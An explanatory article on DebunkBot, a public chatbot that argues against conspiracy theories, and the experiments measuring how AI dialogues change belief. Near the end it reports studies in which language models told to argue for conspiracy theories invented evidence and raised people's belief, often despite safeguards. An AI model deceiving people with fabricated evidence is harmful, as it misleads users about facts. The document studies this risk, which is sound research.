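# DebunkBot: the public AI chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories

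## What DebunkBot is and how a conversation with it works

DebunkBot is a free public website where a visitor describes a conspiracy theory and an AI chatbot argues against it. Thomas Costello (then at American University), Gordon Pennycook (Cornell University) and David Rand (then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) study how people form and change beliefs. They opened the site in September 2024, the same month the journal Science published their experiments with the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. More than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory took part, and the researchers reported that a conversation of about eight minutes lowered belief by roughly 20% on average. In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science awarded the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize, as Bittel reported in *DebunkBot Uses AI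 to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

In an American University interview, *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*, Costello called the website "secondary" to the paper and said the team made it so that people could try the method for themselves. Justin Dollman, who received the site's data from Costello, writes in *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) that the researchers also expected heavy press coverage and wanted a place where the resulting traffic could supply more participants. Visitors therefore have to fill in a questionnaire before they argue with the chatbot and answer more questions afterwards. A revamped version of DebunkBot lists the three researchers and a software developer, David Spitz, as its makers.

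Journalists and press offices often use the name more loosely. Bittel applies it to the chatbot in the *Science* experiments, and Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, applies it to later experiments as well. Participants in those studies talked to a chatbot in a paid survey, not on the public website. Both the surveys and the website use the debunking dialogue, a conversation in which an AI model argues against a conspiracy theory that the person has described.

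### Why a language model

Costello and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as an explanation that attributes an event to a secret, malevolent plot by powerful people. Most theories that fit this definition are implausible, but a few are true, such as the one about MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments.

Many psychologists explain belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it serves. A hidden plot can make a frightening event feel orderly, and knowing about the plot can make a person feel special. If that is why people believe, facts should do little to change their minds. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that the facts believers had heard mostly didn't address their reasons for believing. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics arguing with them. Two people can also believe the same theory for different reasons. One person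 who thinks the September 11 attacks were an inside job may be thinking of the melting point of steel, and another of the nearby building that collapsed although no plane had hit it. A standard rebuttal will leave one of these reasons unanswered, and perhaps both. MIT Sloan quotes Rand as saying that "it's hard to marshal just the right set of facts".

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and developers train it further to answer what a user types. Costello and colleagues thought it suited the task because it can draw on information about almost any subject and fit its answer to the user's particular argument. Costello also told Bittel that a model has an advantage over a human debater in a heated exchange because it doesn't get tired. These abilities make the hypothesis testable, which it barely was when every conversation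 needed a human expert on the theory in question, but they don't show that believers will listen.

### One visit, step by step

Dollman recorded the steps a visitor went through as of January 2025. This example applies them to a hypothetical visitor who believes that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel beams. The visitor's rating is also hypothetical, but the argument and the reply to it come from Rand, who used them in a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima carries.

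The landing page opens with the challenge "Test your beliefs against an AI. Will you change your mind?" Dollman finds this a little antagonistic because it suggests that visitors win by not changing their minds, and because the name DebunkBot already implies that they believe something false. The page also states that visitors will be taking part in a survey. They agree to a consent paragraph, can press a button marked "Do not use my data", and then solve a captcha.

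The visitor then fills in two text boxes on separate pages. The first asks for a theory that they find "particularly credible or compelling", and the second asks what led them to find it compelling. The example visitor types the claim about the government into the first box and the point about jet fuel into the second. The researchers used the same "credible or compelling" wording in the second of the Science experiments. They had asked people in the first experiment for a "significant conspiracy theory", but in the second they only mentioned that some people use that label, which avoided applying it to the participant's own view.

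The site then sends the answers to a language model, which checks whether the visitor has described a conspiracy theory. The September 11 visitor passes. A visitor who fails can continue anyway or switch to a version called "Disagree with experts", which is for beliefs that most people, possibly including experts, would reject. Among visitors who had typed at least 30 characters, Dollman found that the model judged 44% not to have described a conspiracy theory, and 67% of those continued anyway. Nearly three in ten of these visitors therefore started a conversation designed to debunk a conspiracy theory without having described one.

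The AI then condenses the description into a short statement called the focal belief, in the example something like "The US government organised the September 11 attacks." People's own descriptions run from a few words to several paragraphs and often contain more than one claim, so the researchers need a single statement that a person can rate before and after the conversation. The visitor rates their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Suppose the example visitor chooses 80. Dollman points out that because the slider starts at 50, a visitor who clicks through without moving it looks the same as one who is uncertain. The visitor also rates how important the theory is to their beliefs or understanding of the world, on a scale from 1 to 8.

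The AI then appears to start the conversation. If it answered the example visitor much as Rand does, it would point out that a steel structure can fail long before it melts. Steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, and Rand says fires that hot burned for about an hour in the South Tower and nearly two in the North Tower. The visitor's fact about jet fuel would still be true, but it would no longer be evidence for a plot. A general page of reassurance about the official investigation might never have addressed that fact.

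The visitor can reply three times, whether to dispute the answer, bring up more evidence or ask a question, and the AI responds to what they wrote. Most of the AI's messages run to more than 400 words, while most visitors write fewer than 50, and many final messages are just "thanks" or "bye". When Dollman tried the site with the theory that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, he found the tone friendly, like customer service, and the answers rather general. He got the best answer when he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. He concluded that the model was too reactive and argued on the believer's terms. This was only one conversation, but it points to a drawback of the design. A model that answers each person's own reasons may not use its strongest evidence if the person never raises a point which that evidence addresses.

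After the last exchange, the visitor rates the focal belief again. The difference between the two ratings is the site's measure of whether the conversation worked. Optional pages collect demographic details and comments, and the visitor gets the promised feedback as a ranking. In Dollman's example, the visitor's belief changed more than that of about 61% of people whose theories were similarly plausible and important to them.

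### What the model receives

Visitors never see the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation begins. Dollman reproduces the website's short prompt. The model's goal is to "very effectively persuade" users to give up an "epistemically fraught belief", meaning one that rests on poor grounds. The site inserts the visitor's theory here, followed by their belief rating and an explanation of the scale. The rest of the prompt notes that the user's first message will contain their own account of the matter. The model should use that reasoning to persuade the user, help them reflect on and change the belief, and write in simple language that an average person can follow.

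For the September 11 visitor, the model starts with the statement about the government, the number 80 and the instruction to persuade. The first user message is the text about jet fuel and steel, which the visitor typed into a survey box some minutes earlier. The model's first reply answers that text, but on the screen it appears as the first message. Costello and colleagues also used this arrangement in the experiments, to focus the model on the participant's specific claims from the start.

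The prompt contains no facts about September 11 or any other theory. In the Science experiments, the model could not search the web, so any evidence it offered came from its training. The prompt also does not include an instruction to first consider whether the belief might be correct, which matters for the minority of visitors whose belief is true or at least defensible.

### Software, models and the difference from the experiments

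The experiments ran in Qualtrics, a common online survey platform that has no built-in way to hold a conversation with a language model. Costello and colleagues added one with a script in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The script inserted a participant's answers into the fixed instructions and sent the text to OpenAI through its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It then displayed the reply inside the survey. In the second and third rounds, the script also sent both sides' earlier messages so that the model could take them into account. Participants saw a loading screen until each reply was complete.

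Other researchers can reuse this set-up. The *Human-AI interaction Qualtrics template documentation* explains how to import a ready-made survey, enter a key for OpenRouter (a service that passes requests to various companies' models), and choose a model by changing a single field. Another field contains the prompt, which has placeholders that the survey fills with each person's theory and belief rating. The website's prompt has the same two placeholders, so the site probably uses some version of the same code. For later experiments the team used Vegapunk, a tool for building language models into Qualtrics surveys.

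*Integrating Generative AI into Experiments*, a set of slides by Costello, Rand and colleagues, acknowledges drawbacks to letting a model deliver the treatment. Nobody can fully control what the model writes, each participant gets something different, and studies become hard to reproduce as models change. The last problem is already visible in the list of models the team has used.

For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), for instance, Costello, Rabb and colleagues switched to Google's Gemini for conversations about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, because it had done well in preliminary tests. They used a newer Gemini after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. In both studies, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o still handled some tasks outside the conversation, such as sorting conspiracy theories from other views. PsyPost's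 *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a further experiment with 955 participants, which also accepted beliefs that most experts would reject, much like the website's alternative version.

| Where the conversation took place | Date | Model that argued | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Science experiment | January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 3 rounds |
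| Second Science experiment | February and March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-0125-preview) | 3 rounds |
| Trump experiment | July 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | at least 5 rounds |
| DebunkBot website | September 2024 to January 2025 | gpt-4-1106-preview or gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 3 replies from the visitor |
| Experiment with 955 people | published 2025 | GPT-4o | 2 rounds |
| Kirk experiment | September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | at least 5 rounds |
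| DebunkBot website | by February 2026 | Gemini, version not stated | not stated |

The early website and the second Science experiment look nearly identical to the person using them, but they differ in who takes part and what the researchers can compare them with. A survey company recruited and paid the experiments' participants, who were chosen to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Website visitors come by choice, often because they are curious about the chatbot. The experiments also randomly assigned 40% of participants to a control group that talked with the AI about something else, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats, so the researchers could see how much ratings changed without any debunking. The website has no control group. The researchers excluded from their analysis anyone who rated the focal belief below 50 or said that the AI had summarised it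 wrongly, whereas a website visitor can argue for a theory they rate at 0. A fall in ratings on the website is therefore much weaker evidence than the same fall in an experiment.

The site still appears to be in use. Bittel wrote in February 2026 that it had moved from GPT-4 to Gemini, and quoted Costello recommending it as an aid to critical thinking. In the To Vima interview, Rand advises anyone with a conspiracy-minded friend to pull up the site on a phone and let the friend talk to it. The exact Gemini model is less clear. Uko's December 2026 article is tagged GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those are the models from the experiments, and the website may well use another.

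## Experiments on whether and why the conversations change beliefs

In 2024, Costello and colleagues published two experiments in Science with a total of 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories. They randomly assigned each participant to either the debunking dialogue or a control group, which chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or dogs and cats.

In the first experiment, ratings fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.8 to 19.7. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points.

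Part of any fall in ratings can be chance. Someone who puts a slider at 85 might put it at 80 a few minutes later for no particular reason. The researchers kept only people who started at 50 or above, so the first ratings were more likely to be unusually high for the person than unusually low, and the second should drift down a little. This effect is called regression to the mean. The control group's ratings fell by only about 1% in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

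### What "20%" means

The widely quoted 20% is the relative fall in the debunking group's average rating, which dropped by 21.4% of its starting value in the first experiment and 19.4% in the second. It is not the share of believers who gave up the theory. A person who starts at 80 and falls by 20% ends at 64, still on the "true" side of the scale. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

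The change lasted for at least two months. Costello and colleagues contacted the first experiment's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant difference from their ratings right after the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the debunking group would still have been 12.7 points lower. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell, by about 3 points at first and 2.5 points after two months.

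These exact figures are now under review. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises the editorial expression of concern that Science published about the paper in June 2026. The published analysis code did not screen participants in the way the article described, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent Science a corrected analysis, which the journal was still evaluating, and reported that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. New data are more reassuring. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own at Dartmouth College.

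### Removing one ingredient at a time

The model in a debunking dialogue might persuade someone through its evidence, its apparent neutrality, its long and fluent answers, or its politeness over several rounds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the effects of these features in two experiments with 2,193 believers. The first used GPT-4 and compared a close copy of the original conversation with seven variations.

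| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in rating (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model had to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Debate | The instructions presented the chat as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Disclosed aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
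| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| General statement | The focal belief left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Rating first | Participants rated the belief before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 |

The last two versions address an objection to how the researchers measure belief. The AI's summary of a theory often includes the person's evidence, for example that the government organised the September 11 attacks *because jet fuel cannot melt steel*. Someone who concedes the point about steel might then lower their rating while still blaming the government. But ratings fell by no less when the summary left out the evidence. The 2024 data also count against the objection. For 303 people in the first Science experiment, the theory closely resembled an item on a fixed questionnaire, and their ratings of that item fell by 12 points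 more than in the control group.

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the baseline. The model still told people that their theory was false, but then used analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. When GPT-4o rated the opening messages for rapport, this version scored about the same as the baseline, so a lack of warmth probably doesn't explain why it persuaded so few people.

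"Facts" is a loose term for what the instruction removed, which included figures, named sources and logical rebuttals. Because they were all removed at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The evidence also doesn't have to be true to persuade. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can persuade undecided people to believe a conspiracy theory.

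The other comparisons could have missed real differences because most of the variations had only around 130 people. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. For example, disclosing the AI's aim could plausibly have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by as much as 2.5. The results make it unlikely that neutrality, politeness or length accounts for most of the effect, but any of them could contribute a few points.

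The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a back-and-forth conversation was necessary. Belief ratings fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue and by 1.4 points in a control group. They fell by 11.8 points when participants read a single message that answered their stated reasons and had no chance to reply. Costello and colleagues estimate that this message had 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Most of the persuasion seems to happen in the AI's first answer, and the later rounds may add a little.

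In this experiment, about 5% of people quit during the full dialogue, compared with 2.4% in the control group and under 1% of those who got the single message. This could exaggerate the dialogue's effect if the people who quit were the ones the argument annoyed. The researchers therefore counted everyone who quit as having no change in belief, and the dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control conversation.

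### Do people only say that they have changed their minds?

Participants can usually guess what the researchers hope for, so some might lower their belief ratings after the conversation to be agreeable. The version without facts counts against this explanation, since the AI's position was just as obvious there. Telling participants the AI's aim in advance also should have made ratings fall further if they were just being agreeable, but it did not.

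The most direct test is *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues published by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. One group talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk their belief. A second talked to the model about working from home. A third also talked to it about working from home, then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message made the researchers' view clear but gave no reasons for it.

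The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points more than the bare warning. The warning alone therefore lowered belief by roughly 4 points more than the unrelated conversation, about as much as GPT-4 did without facts. Contradicting people seems to lower their belief a little, perhaps partly out of compliance, and giving them reasons lowers it a good deal more. The test isn't perfect, because a short message probably puts less social pressure on someone than a whole conversation does.

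The effect faded more here than in the Science experiment. About a month later, Rabb and colleagues found 49% of the original effect remaining. It shrank mostly because the control group's ratings fell in the meantime. The debunking group's average dropped from 82.3 to 67.4 after the conversation and had risen only to 70.3 by the follow-up.

### A chatbot that asks questions

If evidence is what persuades people, a chatbot that offers none should change beliefs less. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built such a chatbot for *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. It used street epistemology, a style of conversation in which a questioner asks people how they came to a belief and how reliable that route was. The chatbot asked people first for their reasons for believing a theory and then for their doubts, without adding any facts. It was meant for people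 who believed a theory but not completely, and the study had 2,036 participants.

Belief fell, but not significantly more than it did among people who typed their own reasons or doubts into a text box. It also fell by about as much when people reflected on their doubts about claims such as the health benefits of spicy food. Meyer and colleagues had no group that did nothing between the two ratings, and they deliberately picked theories that people rated around 8 out of 10, so regression to the mean could explain some of the change. This also prevents a fair comparison between the size of their effect and that of a debunking dialogue.

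Their result raises the possibility that writing causes some of the change in belief in the debunking experiments, where people write out their reasons before the AI replies. But people in the control groups of the Science experiments and of *Just the Facts* also wrote out their reasons, and their ratings hardly moved.

### Does the messenger have to be an AI?

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in belief change between participants told they were talking to an AI and those told they were talking to an expert. The label might have mattered because a machine seems impartial and can't gloat, which could make its corrections easier to accept than a person's. An AI wrote all the replies. Across the 955 participants, ratings fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other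 beliefs that experts reject.

The hint that the expert was human did not convince everyone. In comments afterwards, 45% of the participants given this hint clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The study also had no control group that held an unrelated conversation, and more than 40% of participants dropped out under each label.

Researchers outside the DebunkBot team got a different answer when they tested whether it matters that people know they are talking to an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a conspiracy theory they held. When participants knew they were talking to an AI, belief fell by 7.9 points more than in a control group. When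 they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, it fell by 13.8 points more than in the control group. To keep up the deception, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on matters of health. But their comparison may make the human label look more persuasive than it is, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade in general. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether an AI label reduces persuasion, but neither found that it increases it. *Just the Facts* also reports that people with low trust in AI still changed their ratings by about 11 points, somewhat less than those with high trust.

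### When there are few facts to offer

A language model can draw on many existing rebuttals of an old conspiracy theory, but far fewer of one that is a week old. Costello and colleagues ran their Trump experiment with 472 believers 3 to 11 days after the assassination attempt, and their Kirk experiment with 1,042 believers about a week after the killing. A debunking dialogue lowered belief more than an unrelated chat did, by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. These effects are roughly half the size of those in the Science experiments, although the models and conversation lengths also differed.

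A third group in each experiment read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, with sources. The dialogue lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment, so the list itself lowered belief by only about one point. Facts seem to persuade people only if they address each person's own reasons for believing, and those reasons often differ. In the antisemitism study, 60% of the distinct claims that people made for the "Great Replacement" theory came from only one participant each.

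The Trump conversations also count against the view that evidence alone explains the change in belief. The gunman had left no manifesto, and Gemini argued from evidence less often than GPT-4 had when discussing older theories. It used more of its sentences to stress how little anyone knew, ask questions and recommend credible sources. Belief in a plot still fell. Costello and colleagues suggest this happened because people did not yet hold such new beliefs firmly, and because there was as little evidence for a plot as against one.

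Dropout was a bigger concern here. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat and none in the group that read the list. In the main results, the researchers treated the beliefs of those who quit as unchanged. Under a much harsher assumption about who had left, the dialogue still did better than the unrelated chat, but its advantage over the list was no longer certain. In the Kirk experiment, both advantages held under the harsher assumption.

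The experiments found only weak evidence that the conversations made people more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the next event. After police found a second gunman on Trump's property two months later, people who had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth. But after the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for who had returned to the study.

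### Needs, evidence and the hardest believers

These experiments are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the view that psychological needs sustain belief. The same conversation lost about two thirds of its effect when the model gave no reasons. *Just the Facts* also found that belief fell further when the model relied more on evidence and cited sources, but it found no such link for rapport, a category that included attention to psychological needs. This second result is only a correlation, but it agrees with the experimental one.

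Psychological needs may still explain why people take up a conspiracy theory, or why most of them continue to lean towards it after hearing good arguments against it. The conversations tend to have less effect on beliefs that matter more to people. Among people in the Science experiments who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group, and the true figure could be close to zero or as high as 11. Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect among the most antisemitic participants, and Meyer and colleagues found no significant effect of their chatbot among the most conspiratorial third of participants.

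Other results point to more flexibility. In the Science experiments, belief still fell by about 9 points among people in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, it fell by 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important and by 14.7 points among the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. People who said that beliefs should follow the evidence changed more than others, but they were asked this 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led some to see themselves as open-minded.

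Changing a belief also doesn't necessarily change related attitudes. In the antisemitism study, the debunking dialogue made no overall difference to how favourably participants viewed Jews. But among the 266 who initially viewed Jews unfavourably, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

Almost all of these participants were Americans who answer online surveys for money. Those in *Just the Facts* were better educated and less religious than the country as a whole. They signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, so the experiments didn't attract only people who wanted to argue with a chatbot. The effect also held, at 11 points, in an extra experiment for the Science paper with a pool of less attentive survey-takers. But none of the studies recruited from groups or events organised around a conspiracy theory, where the most committed believers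 are likely to be.

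## Factual accuracy and the risk of persuading people of falsehoods

Debunking dialogues persuade people mainly through evidence, so it matters whether that evidence is true. In the original design, GPT-4 Turbo drew all of its evidence from its training. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, and people can rarely check what they read during a chat.

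The Trump and Kirk experiments concerned events that happened after Gemini's training ended, so Costello and colleagues put a list of facts from major news organisations into the system prompt. The list separated confirmed facts from already refuted rumours and marked some questions as open, such as the Trump gunman's motive. In the Trump experiment, Gemini had no other source of information about the shooting. In the Kirk experiment it could also search the web, but only to verify facts.

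Gemini still wrongly claimed in 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment that Kirk had not been murdered, although the first sentence of its instructions mentioned his assassination. If all 34 took place in the debunking group, that is about 3% of the group's conversations. Perhaps Gemini's training, which ended while Kirk was alive, outweighed the text in the prompt. Seven of the 34 people held a conspiracy theory about the killing and so counted towards the main results. Costello and colleagues kept them in the analysis and found that leaving them out made no substantive difference to the immediate effects. This is reassuring about the size of the effect, but the chatbot told some people who doubted the official account of the murder that there had been no murder.

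A list of facts written within days of an event also depends heavily on what officials have said by then. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies, and they hope debunking would fail in those cases, at least if evidence of the plot is available. In the first week it often won't be, and the model would then be instructed to argue against a real plot using a list of facts that doesn't mention it.

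### The 128-claim fact-check

For the Science paper, Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess every claim in example conversations on 11 major topics. Of the 128 claims, the fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no liberal or conservative bias.

Finding no false claims among the 128 checked makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 Turbo was regularly making things up about well-known theories, but it doesn't show that errors were negligible. Even if the 128 claims had been independent, the true rate of false claims could be as high as about 2.3%. They weren't independent, because many came from the same conversation. GPT-4 made around 13 specific claims per conversation in *Just the Facts*, so a 2.3% rate would put a false claim in about one conversation in four.

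The fact-check's choice of topics probably made the model look more accurate too. It left out about 29% of the theories in the experiments because they fitted none of the topic groups. These are the more unusual theories, and a model is more likely to make mistakes on subjects that its training text rarely mentions. The result also applies to one model from early 2024, and the website has since moved to Gemini.

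A much larger check of a newer model measured a higher rate of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used software with web access to score claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories under instructions to be accurate, 4% of its claims scored below 40, which the researchers counted as false, or roughly one false claim in every two conversations. The software makes mistakes, and its standard may differ from the human fact-checker's, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o was less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo. But it is a reason not to quote "127 out of 128" as the method's general accuracy.

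Checking claims one by one also can't detect what a model leaves out. A rebuttal can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and this is most likely when the person's belief is correct.

### When the belief is true or unsettled

The prompt tells the model to talk the person out of the belief, on the assumption that it is false. In the second Science experiment, 1.2% of participants, probably about 19 people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra or the ECHELON surveillance programme. Compared with the control group, their belief rose by 6.5 points after the dialogue, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The model may therefore have done no harm, or it may have greatly weakened people's belief in something true.

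In the same experiment, the effect on true theories differed significantly from the effect on the rest. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the theories that GPT-4 Turbo had rated least plausible, and by a non-significant 5.5 points for those it had rated second most plausible, a mixture of true statements and innocuous theories. The dialogue therefore seems to work better against less plausible theories. This could be because the model had less to say against the more plausible ones, or because people had better reasons for believing them.

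The effect on other beliefs is less encouraging. The questionnaire in the first Science experiment listed three true conspiracies alongside the 15 false ones. If the dialogue made people better at telling them apart, the gap between belief in the true and false items should have grown. It grew by only 1.5 points more than in the control group, just short of statistical significance. Because belief in the false items fell by about 3 points, belief in the true ones probably fell a little too. Some of the drop in other conspiracy beliefs may therefore come from suspicion of anything that looks like a conspiracy theory.

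Many beliefs are neither clearly true nor clearly false. One example is the belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which Dollman discussed with the website's chatbot. The prompt still directs the chatbot to weaken such beliefs, and a visitor whose rating falls from 60 to 20 counts as a success whether or not 20 is closer to what the evidence supports. The wording of the belief also matters. The Science questionnaire included the claim that the Chinese government produced the virus in a laboratory, which is much stronger than the claim that a virus escaped from one by accident.

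Dollman saw the problem more clearly in the website's "Disagree with experts" version. He suggested that ketogenic diets have health benefits beyond reducing calories, and rated his confidence in this at 55, close to complete uncertainty. The model argued against him as if he were certain of something ludicrous. He proposes a "CalibrationBot" instead, which would compare a visitor's confidence with the plausibility of the claim and argue towards a reasonable level of belief. The website already estimates plausibility but, as far as he could tell, uses it only to rank visitors' results. A CalibrationBot would be fairer to people with defensible beliefs, but it would still depend on a language model's judgement of each claim's plausibility.

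The check at the start of the survey doesn't solve this, because it tests whether a belief is a conspiracy theory, not whether it is false. In the experiments published in Science, GPT-4 Turbo checked for belief in a conspiracy theory "or something quite like a conspiracy theory", and MK Ultra passes that test. The researchers also tried a prompt that listed the Watergate cover-up and the tobacco industry's concealment of the harms of smoking as examples of statements that are *not* conspiracy theories. This would have filtered out some famous true cases, but filtering out little-known ones would still have depended on the model recognising them. The researchers chose the looser prompt because it agreed better with Costello's coding of 200 statements. Only 60% of statements counted as conspiracy theories under every version of the check, so the category has no clear boundary.

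Few of the theories people bring are true. In the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues used their fact-checking software on the theories themselves and classed 91% as false, 2% as true, and the rest as in between. Users of a public website will still regularly bring theories that are true or uncertain.

### Telling a model to argue for the theory

A chatbot can also mislead because the person who writes its prompt wants it to. The 2026 paper, an expanded version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tests this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model that argued against the theory or one that argued for it ("bunking"). In three of the experiments, they told both models to make the strongest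 case they could and allowed them to invent evidence.

In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. In the second, with 814 people, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The sizes of the rise and fall did not differ significantly in either experiment. OpenAI's safeguards made little practical difference, as the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to.

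One participant gave an initial rating of 49 to the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the claim using fabricated evidence, and the participant's rating rose to 99.

The third experiment added an instruction to be accurate, and the fourth compared four newer models under their developers' default safety settings. The table covers only the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for the theory.

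| Model | Average change in belief (points) | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so the figures are simply changes in ratings from before to after the conversation. That is probably a minor problem, because ratings hardly change in such groups. A bigger limitation is that all participants started out undecided, so the results don't show that a model could convert a firm sceptic.

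The averages also don't show how often beliefs changed by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Bunking more often persuaded people that there might be something to the theory, while debunking more often led them to drop it.

In the first two experiments, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than those of the debunking model, and saw the two as equally unbiased. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that the bunking model seemed friendlier because it agreed with something people already half believed. The paper is inconsistent about the ratings, however. A later passage that combines all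 four experiments reports higher ratings for the debunking model, but in either case people's impressions of the chatbot did little to protect them from being misled.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After each bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and an AI then rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the bunking conversation. The participant who had gone from 49 to 99 finished at 10. But this correction came immediately, from a model that had the full transcript of the first conversation. Outside an experiment, someone who has talked to a deceptive chatbot will rarely get such a correction.

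People were also less willing to repeat the falsehoods than to believe them. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking by Claude or Grok, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, not quite a statistically significant change, and Gemini produced no clear change. Costello and colleagues suspect that people are more careful about claims they make in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. However, the posts were hypothetical, and people can act on a false belief without posting about it.

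### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer gave GPT-4o permission to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The bunking effect shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0. The researchers call these results exploratory because they didn't preregister this experiment separately, but the difference is large.

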